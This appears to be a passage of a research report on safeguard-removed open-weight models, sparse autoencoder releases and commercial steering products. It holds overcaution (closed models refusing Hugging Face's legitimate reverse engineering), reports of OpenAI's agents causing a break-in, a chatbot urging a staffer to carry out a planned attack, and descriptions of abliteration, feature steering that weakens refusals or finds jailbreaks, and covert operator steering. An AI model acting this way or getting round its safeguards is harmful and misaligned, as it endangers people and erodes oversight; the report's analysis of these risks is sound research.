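The developer of one tool that automates safeguard removal told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The number of models is hard to reconcile with the count by 10a Labs, which found only about 1,500 new originals, made by all methods, in the four and a half months after the tool's release. His total may include compressed copies.

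Even an exact download count would be a poor measure of harm. A security researcher who installs a model on ten computers may add ten downloads, while a criminal who downloads it once and sells access to 1,000 customers adds one. Many people download a model out of curiosity and never use it again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also notes that public download data are less precise than Hugging Face's internal data, which exclude duplicates. Neither covers what people ask a model running on their own computers.

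### The contribution of interpretability research

Abliteration is based on the finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal largely depends on one internal direction, and Lin and colleagues describe the method as an application of that finding. NCITE says no abliterated model existed in 2023, which is consistent with this origin. WXXI News reports that NCITE's research also found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered by other methods.

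The largest increase in altered models came more than a year after the finding. When the automated tool appeared in November 2025, production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338, according to 10a Labs, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. With the tool, people could apply the finding without the expertise they had previously needed.

The tool accounts for only part of this growth. In its first month, people made 132 models with it, 55.5% of the total, and about 106 without it. In early 2026, people made 338 models a month, 54% of them with the tool and about 155 in other ways. Both figures for models made without the tool exceed the earlier monthly average of 89, although that average covers 22 months and growth may have already begun during that period.

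Uncensored models would exist without the finding, because people were already making them by fine-tuning. The finding seems to have considerably increased the number of models and makers, and to have had less effect on how much the models are used. 10a Labs found that new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared, as models became easier to install. Application developers apparently already had enough altered models to choose from, and were held back by the inconvenience of installing them.

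### Press tests and demonstrations to Congress

The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered models. The newspaper used the automated tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison, a subject the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

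These tests are good evidence that the models comply with harmful requests and that altering them no longer takes much skill. They are weaker evidence of danger, because The Irish Times does not report whether experts checked the answers or how much of the same information a search engine would have provided. These gaps matter for the questions about poison and gas, where a wrong answer may be useless, but much less for the stories, where the text itself is the harmful product. Alice, which sells protection against the misuse of AI, argues that public discussion of safety has focused too much on closed models.

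Google told the newspaper that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates its own models before release. A person close to Meta said the company does not release models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Pre-release evaluations are informative about altered models only if the developer tests what a model can do without its refusals.

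NCITE demonstrated altered models to members of the House of Representatives on 22 April 2026. A news report reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) describes the closed-door session as open to all House members, while NCITE describes the audience as the 33-member committee. Researchers asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

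NCITE returned on 1 September with demonstrations for all of Congress. A congressional staff member got a chatbot to plan a terrorist attack, then asked whether to go ahead. The chatbot answered, "Yes, you should". Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about this kind of encouragement than about the information, especially for a user with no other social contact.

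Both events made politicians aware of altered models, and Representative Don Bacon had not heard of abliteration before the second event. The events are limited as tests of how dangerous the models are. One congressman reported that the models in April had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but a quick and fluent answer may not be workable. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so outsiders cannot repeat the April comparison.

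### Reported misuse

Evidence of harm outside such tests is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News gives several examples. Someone in a chat room that supported Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls was recommended the automated tool. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography.

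The first of these is an unverified claim, and "uncensored" could refer to a model that never had safeguards. The forum exchange shows that criminals know about the tool, but not that any scam calls followed.

Surveys of software that uses these models are better evidence of what people intend to do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for fraud, hacking and writing malware. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all projects.

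Few of these projects seem to have attracted much attention. Together they had just over 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or about seven each. Stars do not measure how many people use a project, and criminals have good reason not to leave them, but the low average suggests that many of the projects are small experiments.

Lin and colleagues searched for publicly available applications and identified 52 web services based on uncensored models. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Common uses included erotic role-play, some of it involving child sexual abuse. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal services. This is stronger evidence of misuse than an anonymous boast, but it covers models altered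 by any method, so it does not isolate the effect of abliteration.

### Legitimate uses

A model that refuses to discuss attacks can hinder people who defend against them. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, accepts that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Hunter adds that the police could use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack.

Hugging Face encountered excessive refusals in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reports that safeguards on advanced closed models blocked the company's attempts at reverse engineering because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. CBS News does not describe these models as altered, so the episode supports the case for open weights more directly than the case for removing refusals.

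### Paid access to hosted models

People can now use a safeguard-removed model without running it themselves. In September 2026 a start-up in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the start-up says it removed the mechanisms behind refusal and left the model's other abilities unchanged. It advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity work and testing AI agents, and says the model will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

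A co-founder of the start-up argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to work as fast as possible. SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report says some security firms find models with their safeguards removed useful, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The start-up lets customers add their own restrictions, but it launched the service without robust identity checks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

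Similar services existed earlier. 10a Labs describes another company that commissioned an uncensored model and charged $0.20 per million input tokens. Volunteers then made 73 compressed copies of the model that people could run at home.

Hosting gives people without powerful computers access to powerful altered models. It also lets an operator monitor requests and close accounts, which is not possible when users run downloaded copies. Whether hosting increases or reduces the risk therefore depends heavily on how well the operator checks its customers.

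### The argument over concentrated control

The developer of the automated tool told NPR that an AI model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone may ask. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent.

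Hunter's worry about encouragement responds to the first part of this argument. A search engine may return a page about explosives, but it does not praise the user's plan or keep the conversation going. The critics also reply that more people can now remove safeguards. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that doing so may once have required an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average one.

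The developer is right that restrictions on public copies would do little to stop governments or large companies from altering models privately. But his argument about power supports open weights better than it supports removing refusals. Someone who runs an ordinary open-weight model is already independent of the model's original developer. Removing refusals adds only the answers the model would have refused to give. Some of those are valuable, as the security researchers say, but access to instructions for fraud does little to balance the power of large companies.

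### Enforcement by hosting platforms

Lin and colleagues say that uncensored models violate Hugging Face's content policy but that the company acts only when users report them. GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits security researchers. A tool that removes refusals can support attacks as well as education and research, so a rule based on purpose is difficult to apply.

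Deleting a model has less effect once others have copied it. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 compressed copies on other people's accounts, an average of more than nine each, so deleting the originals would have left most of the supply online. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms.

The copying is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the compressed copies, according to 10a Labs. One of them, which made 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, although it is not clear who removed it. Acting against a few busy accounts might therefore reduce the supply more than acting against hundreds of producers. The effect might not last, because people who already have the files can upload them again, and the developer of the automated tool says he is preparing for platforms to remove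 abliterated models.

According to NPR's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says hosting platforms can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, and recommends that developers assess potential harm before release. It acknowledges that legitimate and malicious uses are hard to tell apart once the weights are public. Developers can also filter the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models, but Ethayarajh warns that this could make a model "naive" and unable to recognise when someone is using it maliciously.

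### Open letters and government policy

The political dispute has mostly been about open-weight models in general. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) describes a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit their use. In 2025, the US Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models.

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published a letter opposing a ban. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and CBS News later reported more than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The full text, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting open models on safety grounds.

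The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories include Hugging Face, GitHub, Goodfire and the company that had commissioned its own uncensored model.

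Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier. The letter's argument about inspection is sound for flaws that a developer can correct in the next version, but not for safeguard removal, where the person running the model wants the flaw and can ignore any correction.

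Federal policy in the United States does little to restrict safeguard-removed models. In September 2026 Gizmodo reported that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The administration's voluntary framework for government checks before release exempted open-source models. NCITE's director, Gina Ligon, said the September demonstration had informed the people who would write the laws. Neither her centre's account of that event nor the House committee's account of the April one mentions a bill on altered models.

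## Released sparse autoencoders, feature libraries and steering tools

Anyone with a model's weights can compute a refusal direction quickly, because it is a single vector. Cataloguing thousands of the model's other concepts requires sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and training good ones for every layer of a large model is expensive. Several companies and research groups have therefore trained and published SAEs for open-weight models. A feature library consists of a set of SAEs, labels for their features, and software for searching the features and steering the model with them.

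### How to build a feature library

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. People who build feature libraries follow much the same steps.

They first train an SAE on the activations at one layer, then repeat this for the other layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this for seven of its models. In Qwen3.5-27B, each activation has 5,120 entries and each SAE has 81,920 features. The encoder has a weight for every pairing of an entry with a feature, and so does the decoder, which gives

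2 × 5,120 × 81,920 ≈ 839 million weights.

The model has 64 layers, so a full set of SAEs has about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself.

Another language model then labels the features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels by giving a language model a label and a shuffled list of texts, and asking it which texts activate the feature. Labels for features that were active less often scored slightly better. Some labels are useless. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature libraries, one feature of Llama 3.3 70B is labelled "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", with no score to indicate that the label is unreliable.

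A user can find features by searching the labels or comparing examples. To find features for a language, Deng and colleagues take a feature's average activation on text in that language and subtract its average on text in other languages. Suppose one feature averages 9 on Chinese text and 1 on other text, while another averages 12 and 11. The first scores 8 and the second scores 1, so the first is the better candidate even though the second is more active on Chinese. In one example, a Qwen model switched to Chinese while answering a question in English. The team found a highly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

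Steering a model too strongly can make its answers less accurate. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate. The style changed completely at a strength of about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still correct, at 1 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. The language model that graded the answers still gave high marks at 1.4 because it graded only coherence and style.

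### What developers have released

In 2024 OpenAI published code for training SAEs, a set of SAEs for GPT-2, and a web page for viewing features. It also trained an SAE on GPT-4 but kept the SAE's weights private. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, in the same year. The table shows four other releases.

| Release | Models | SAEs | Features per SAE | Licence |
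|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256, covering every layer | About 32,000 or 128,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Goodfire, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One per model | – | Meta's Llama licences |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Several for every layer | About 16,000 to 1 million | CC BY 4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 544, covering every layer | About 32,000 to 128,000 | Qwen's own |

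The Apache licence on OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope* and the Creative Commons licence on Gemma Scope 2 both allow commercial use. Goodfire requires users to accept Meta's terms for Llama, and Qwen applies its own licence.

Google DeepMind (2025) believes Gemma Scope 2 is the largest release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory, and says producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind trained more than a trillion parameters in total. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that such suites still require more resources than probes and steering vectors.

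In December 2024, McGrath and colleagues wrote that releasing SAEs for the leading open models would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. They promised to develop safety evaluations as their work grew. Their argument was about the models of 2024, so it may not apply to SAEs for stronger models.

Deng and colleagues are more worried about misuse. They concede that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against it, and they forbid using the tools to produce harmful content. They also forbid interfering with a model's capabilities for anything but scientific research. Taken literally, this rule might prohibit steering a commercial product, although much of their paper is about improving models for practical use. Alibaba can withdraw an offender's permission, but it can't see what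 someone does with a downloaded file.

### What a library adds for a safety researcher

A person with a model's weights can already train probes and compute steering vectors from labelled examples. A feature library's marginal uplift is what it adds to these methods, which depends on what the person wants to do.

Safety researchers who already know which concept they are looking for often gain little from a feature library, because ordinary probes usually detect a known concept better than SAE features do. McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems still includes finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

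A feature library can be more useful for finding gaps in safety training data. Deng and colleagues identified safety-related features in Qwen3-8B and wrote artificial training examples to activate them. They then trained the model on different mixtures of real and artificial examples, along with general instructions.

| Safety examples used in training | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Overall safety accuracy |
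|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 artificial without feature targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 artificial aimed at features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Targeting features gave nearly the same overall accuracy as a set of real examples fifteen times as large. Overall accuracy gives equal weight to resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts, and the library improved only how often the model answered harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded slightly more often than with 8,000 real examples.

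In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O’Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered a model by strengthening SAE features that control refusal. The model resisted attacks better, but its general performance got worse.

### What it adds for a product developer

The clearest measured gains are in product quality. To reduce language switching, Deng and colleagues penalised SAE features for unwanted languages during training, so the finished model needed no steering. They report that the share of responses in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for a rival penalty method. The advantage was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66% with the SAE method and to 0.70% with the rival. Across two Qwen models, three languages and two dataset sizes, the SAE method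 had the lowest rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is better evidence for SAEs than most, though it comes from the team that built the library.

The team had less success using steering to generate better answers for a model to learn from. Steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps, and it made the text less fluent. The researchers then used steering to produce bad answers instead, making one answer in each group repeat itself endlessly so that reinforcement learning could penalise it. Models seldom repeat themselves like this during ordinary training, so they have few chances to learn not to. The method sharply reduced repetition in all three models tested. The largest model's score on a multilingual mathematics test also rose from 76.6 to 82.4, compared with 77.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but some other scores fell.

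Some developers use SAEs only to make text generation faster. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains SAEs for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model. The uploader trained them, without needing a company to release SAEs, to help train a draft model, which is a small model that guesses the next few tokens for a larger one to check. Good guesses let the larger model produce text faster.

McGrath and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer features were better for steering, and expected larger ones to be better for classification. So a developer who wants to change a model's tone and a researcher who wants to detect rare behaviour may need different SAEs for the same model.

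### What it adds for someone planning misuse

A would-be criminal who has a model's weights gains the least from these tools. He can remove the model's refusals without an SAE for a few dollars, or download a copy that someone else has altered, and then ask it for what he wants.

Deng and colleagues remark that undesirable behaviours are easier to induce than correct ones. They wanted bad text for a model to learn to avoid, so it did not matter if steering made the text clumsy. Working malware, however, requires correct answers, and the pirate experiment suggests that strong steering makes answers less accurate. Steering towards a theme might help a little with abusive or violent stories, where accuracy matters less.

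The more plausible danger is to models whose weights the attacker does not have. McDougall and colleagues hope that researchers will use Gemma Scope 2 to detect and fix jailbreaks, and also to find new ones. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes work with Haize Labs that used feature steering to look for weaknesses in a model. An attacker could use steering to find weaknesses in an open-weight model, then try to exploit them in a closed one. The closed model's developer can patch a weakness once it learns of it, so the danger depends on who finds the weakness first. Attackers already have automated jailbreaks that need no internal access, and a feature library would have to improve on those to make much difference.

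### Filtering out harmful features

Goodfire removed what it called toxic features before releasing its SAEs, and it invites safety researchers to apply for access to them. McGrath and colleagues say the company removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so the share of harmful features was smaller. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the researchers trace to the chat logs they used for training.

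Deleting a feature from an SAE does not change the model, which still represents the concept. Anyone with the weights can compute a direction for the concept from labelled examples. Deleting the feature only removes a ready-made direction and the chance of coming across it while browsing.

People can also train their own SAEs. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) did so for two small Qwen3 models, using a public software library with nearly every setting at its default. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) reports that collecting the activations and training took about four hours in total. These SAEs may be much worse than Google DeepMind's, and training one for a 70-billion-parameter model requires far more hardware. But a person interested in only one or two concepts does not need an SAE that captures everything.

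A filter also has to identify which features are dangerous, and their labels don't reliably show this. *Rogue Scalpel* found that most of the SAE features it tested could weaken a refusal, and that the worst of them had a harmless-looking label. Removing every feature that can do this would delete most of the library.

Filtering makes more sense for a hosted service, where customers can reach the activations only through the features the provider offers. Goodfire's service, Ember, combined feature removal with checks on user inputs and model outputs. A customer who was refused could still download Llama and steer it at home. The filter would leave a determined customer without an easy alternative only if the model were closed.

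Google DeepMind's team did nearly the opposite. The public demonstration on Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page covers safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 model. Researchers studying how a model represents violence or fraud need the features that a filter would remove. For an SAE that anyone can download, filtering therefore seems to hinder researchers more than criminals, although it hinders neither group much.

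### Outside scrutiny and academic access

Publishing SAEs lets outsiders check how good they are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 SAEs released by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and OpenMOSS. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, one SAE with about 16,000 features left 22.6% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Another, with four times as many features and about three times as many active at once, left 12.1%. A researcher who searches only the features will miss anything the model represents in the unexplained part.

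The training is harder to repeat. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that both Gemma Scope releases and Qwen-Scope relied on proprietary data. To make the whole process reproducible, the researchers trained their own SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 on a public dataset. The choice of chat versions also matters because most of Qwen-Scope covers base models, which few people use directly.

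Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and potentially disprove. Open models help researchers test such claims, even when the original claim concerns a closed model. In 2025 OpenAI reported finding a "misaligned persona" feature in one of its own models. Andy Arditi, who led the work on the refusal direction, and a collaborator reproduced the finding in Llama and Qwen models, using SAEs that Neuronpedia hosts. Their work suggests that such features are not unique to OpenAI's model, but confirming OpenAI's own measurements would require that model's activations.

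For academics, the main obstacle is often hardware. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up about 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary laboratory computer can hold. Neuronpedia runs Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE and lets researchers send up to four short prompts at a time to see which features respond. It added the model by popular demand, in time for authors to answer their reviewers before a major conference. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page, however, lets visitors search the feature labels but not test their own prompts. Researchers with enough computing power can load the SAEs themselves through a free software library, whose catalogue includes Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page.

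Published files can also outlast the service they were made for. Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo and API, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers who had built on the API needed a replacement, but anyone who had downloaded the SAEs could keep using them.

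## Commercial products that control models from inside

Goodfire's API, since deprecated, was an early attempt to sell steering to software developers. The best-known earlier example of steering was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic let the public use for free for 24 hours in May 2024. It brought almost every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's founders, *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes it as a model in which one feature was set artificially high.

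Anthropic's researchers had used an SAE to find millions of features in Claude, including one for the bridge. They fixed that feature at ten times the highest value it normally reached. Suppose that the highest normal value is 5. For every token, steering then gives

new activation = old activation + (50 − current strength) × feature direction.

In a soup recipe, the current strength of the bridge direction is 0, so each token receives 50 times that direction, and the later layers process the recipe as if it were overwhelmingly about the bridge.

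In the same research, strengthening a feature for scam emails made Claude write one, which it would normally refuse to do. Golden Gate Claude's behavior was too distorted for a paid assistant. A commercial product needs a smaller change with predictable effects.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

In October 2024 Anthropic published a test of whether steering could make such changes. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political opinions. They measured bias on nine subjects, including age, gender and religion, with multiple-choice questions. They also used general knowledge tests to check for damage to the model's abilities.

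Steering changed the model's answers with little loss of general ability at strengths between about −5 and 5 on the researchers' scale, where negative values suppress a feature. Performance fell outside this range, and the model became unusable at the extremes. Two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting several perspectives, reduced bias on all nine subjects with little loss of other abilities.

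Other features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias increased bias in answers about both gender and age. A company that steered a recruitment assistant with this feature and tested it only for gender bias would miss the increase in age bias. The favourable range describes only general ability, so steering within it can still have side effects.

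Anthropic compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so the test could not show whether a written instruction would have worked as well. AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in 2025, compared steering with prompting on two Gemma models, and prompting beat every steering method. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Dana Arad and colleagues later improved SAE steering considerably by choosing features according to their effect on the model's output instead of the texts that activate them. The poor results therefore came partly from bad feature selection, but a company that already has a good prompt would still need a reason to pay for steering.

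### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire, founded in 2024, is a public benefit corporation, whose legal purposes include a public good as well as profit. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes the company's first public product, a chat interface where visitors could adjust the features of a small Llama model. Ember then offered programmers the same kind of control. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Ember gives "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts, and customers can use it to shape a model's behaviour and improve its performance. That description is generous, because Ember is built on SAEs, which leave part of a model's activity unexplained.

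By February 2026 Goodfire was selling a broader product, which its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes as a "model design environment" for studying training data, changing a model's behaviour and monitoring the model in use. Goodfire works on the platform with its customers. Its best-known published result is the hallucination experiment, in which much of the benefit came from running probes alongside the model.

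Silico, Goodfire's newer tool, automates much of a researcher's work. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes it as an agent that takes a research goal, plans experiments, runs them on several computers and returns results that a person can inspect. It can use probes, SAEs, causal tests and data attribution, which traces behaviour to training examples. Developers can use it to adjust a model during training or debug a finished one.

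Ember offered features that Goodfire had already found and filtered, in models that Goodfire ran. Silico works on the customer's own models and data, which makes it more useful to a serious developer, but Goodfire cannot filter features that nobody has found yet. A customer looking for dishonesty would run much the same experiments as one looking for ways to keep users talking longer.

Some of Goodfire's work is scientific research rather than control of chatbots. With the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, it studies models trained on DNA, hoping to find biological relationships that the models have learned but people don't yet know. It also says it identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by the company Prima Mente. Such projects make it hard to judge the demand for steering from Goodfire's list of partners, because a partner's name doesn't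 show how much it pays or which method it uses.

### Selling the removal of censorship

Other companies sell products that change the political behaviour of foreign models, mostly Chinese ones that avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Only some of their methods depend on interpretability. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions about such subjects.

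The start-up CTGT compares a model's activations on sensitive and ordinary prompts to find features connected with censorship, then adjusts those features while the model runs. CTGT reported in 2025 that a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 32% of the company's sensitive test questions before the adjustment and 96% afterwards. Customers can switch off the adjustment more easily than they can undo fine-tuning.

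Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, says it removed censorship from DeepSeek-R1 and made the model about 55% smaller. It used tensor networks, a technique from quantum physics that replaces a large table of weights with several smaller, linked ones. The company tested the modified model with about 25 questions on restricted subjects and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, told MIT Technology Review that claims to have removed censorship completely may be overstated, since so few questions cannot cover a system of information control that keeps changing.

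A higher answer rate is also weak evidence of better answers. A censored model may have learned both to refuse and to repeat an official account. If an edit removes only the refusal, a customer who asks about a protest may get the official account instead. Testing for this requires people who know the subject to check the answers.

Political bias is harder to define than refusal, because the seller has to choose which answers count as neutral. The examples used to find the direction reflect that choice. Suppose a company collects slanted and balanced answers about taxation, and all its slanted examples favour higher taxes. The resulting edit will push answers towards lower taxes, including answers that were already balanced. Customers who see only the word "unbiased" have no way to know this.

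### Correcting errors and slanting answers

Goodfire says it aims to specify exactly how AI behaves. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for doing this from inside the model, beginning with the example of the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Goodfire says OpenAI missed the problem before release because its tests revealed little about what training had changed inside the model. An earlier warning would have helped both OpenAI and its users.

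The operator, the company that runs a model for its users, decides what to steer, and its interests can differ from theirs. For example, a shop could strengthen a feature for enthusiasm whenever its assistant mentions the shop's own brand. A user would see only a friendly recommendation. The Hyperdimensional essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes hypothetical developers who turn down a model's capacity for cheating and deceiving and turn up the good parts, but a shop and its customers might disagree about which parts are good.

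The shop is hypothetical, and no company is publicly known to have secretly steered a commercial model's activations against its users' interests. The closest evidence comes from experiments. When Chen and colleagues steered a chatbot to treat its user as poor, it stopped mentioning direct flights. Korznikov and colleagues made a commercial steering service produce a scam email by strengthening a feature for brand identity, although the customer did the steering and no user was deceived.

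Companies have slanted models' answers in other ways. Chinese developers have used ordinary training to make models avoid political subjects. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. An operator can therefore slant a model's answers without interpretability research.

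Steering mainly adds concealment and flexibility. Users have often persuaded chatbots to reveal their written instructions, but a steering vector contains no text to reveal. Fine-tuning leaves no text either, but it produces a new version of the model each time. With steering, an operator could keep one model and apply a different vector to each user, based on what probes indicate about that user. This is less of a worry for now because prompts still control models more reliably in tests so far. An operator who chose steering for secrecy would get less precise control and a greater risk of side effects that users might notice.

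### Investors and a reported takeover offer

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million. B Capital led the round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion.

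Investors at that price expect large revenues, and frontier developers are obvious customers. On 5 February 2026, Goodfire published both the funding announcement and McGrath's essay on "intentional design". McGrath told critics of the essay that frontier developers were unlikely to be major customers, but Goodfire said in the funding announcement that it partners with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems".

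Later that year OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. A Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that a senior OpenAI manager proposed either a purchase for more than $5 billion or another commercial arrangement. The purchase price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

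There was no deal. According to IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, or 2% of that funding round. Anthropic therefore had little financial influence over Goodfire, though this was its first direct investment in another start-up.

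These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they make the critics' fear about Goodfire's customers more plausible than it was in February. They do not show that OpenAI wanted to train on internals, since its reported aim was to understand failures, and McGrath had always left open the sale of monitoring tools. They also do not refute Neel Nanda's guess that a frontier developer would pay no more than about $25 million for the training method, because a buyer at $5 billion would also have acquired the staff, the software and any later discoveries.

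### Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable

Altman was particularly interested in Goodfire employee Nick Cammarata during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, had helped to popularise the idea that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence.

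Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers had treated it as evidence of superposition. He looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects V-shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pointed flames, and rounded shapes suppress it.

He explains most other apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and gradually comes to detect related things. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

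The table compares Cammarata's recent figures with earlier ones. A neuron's output in recent models can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole".

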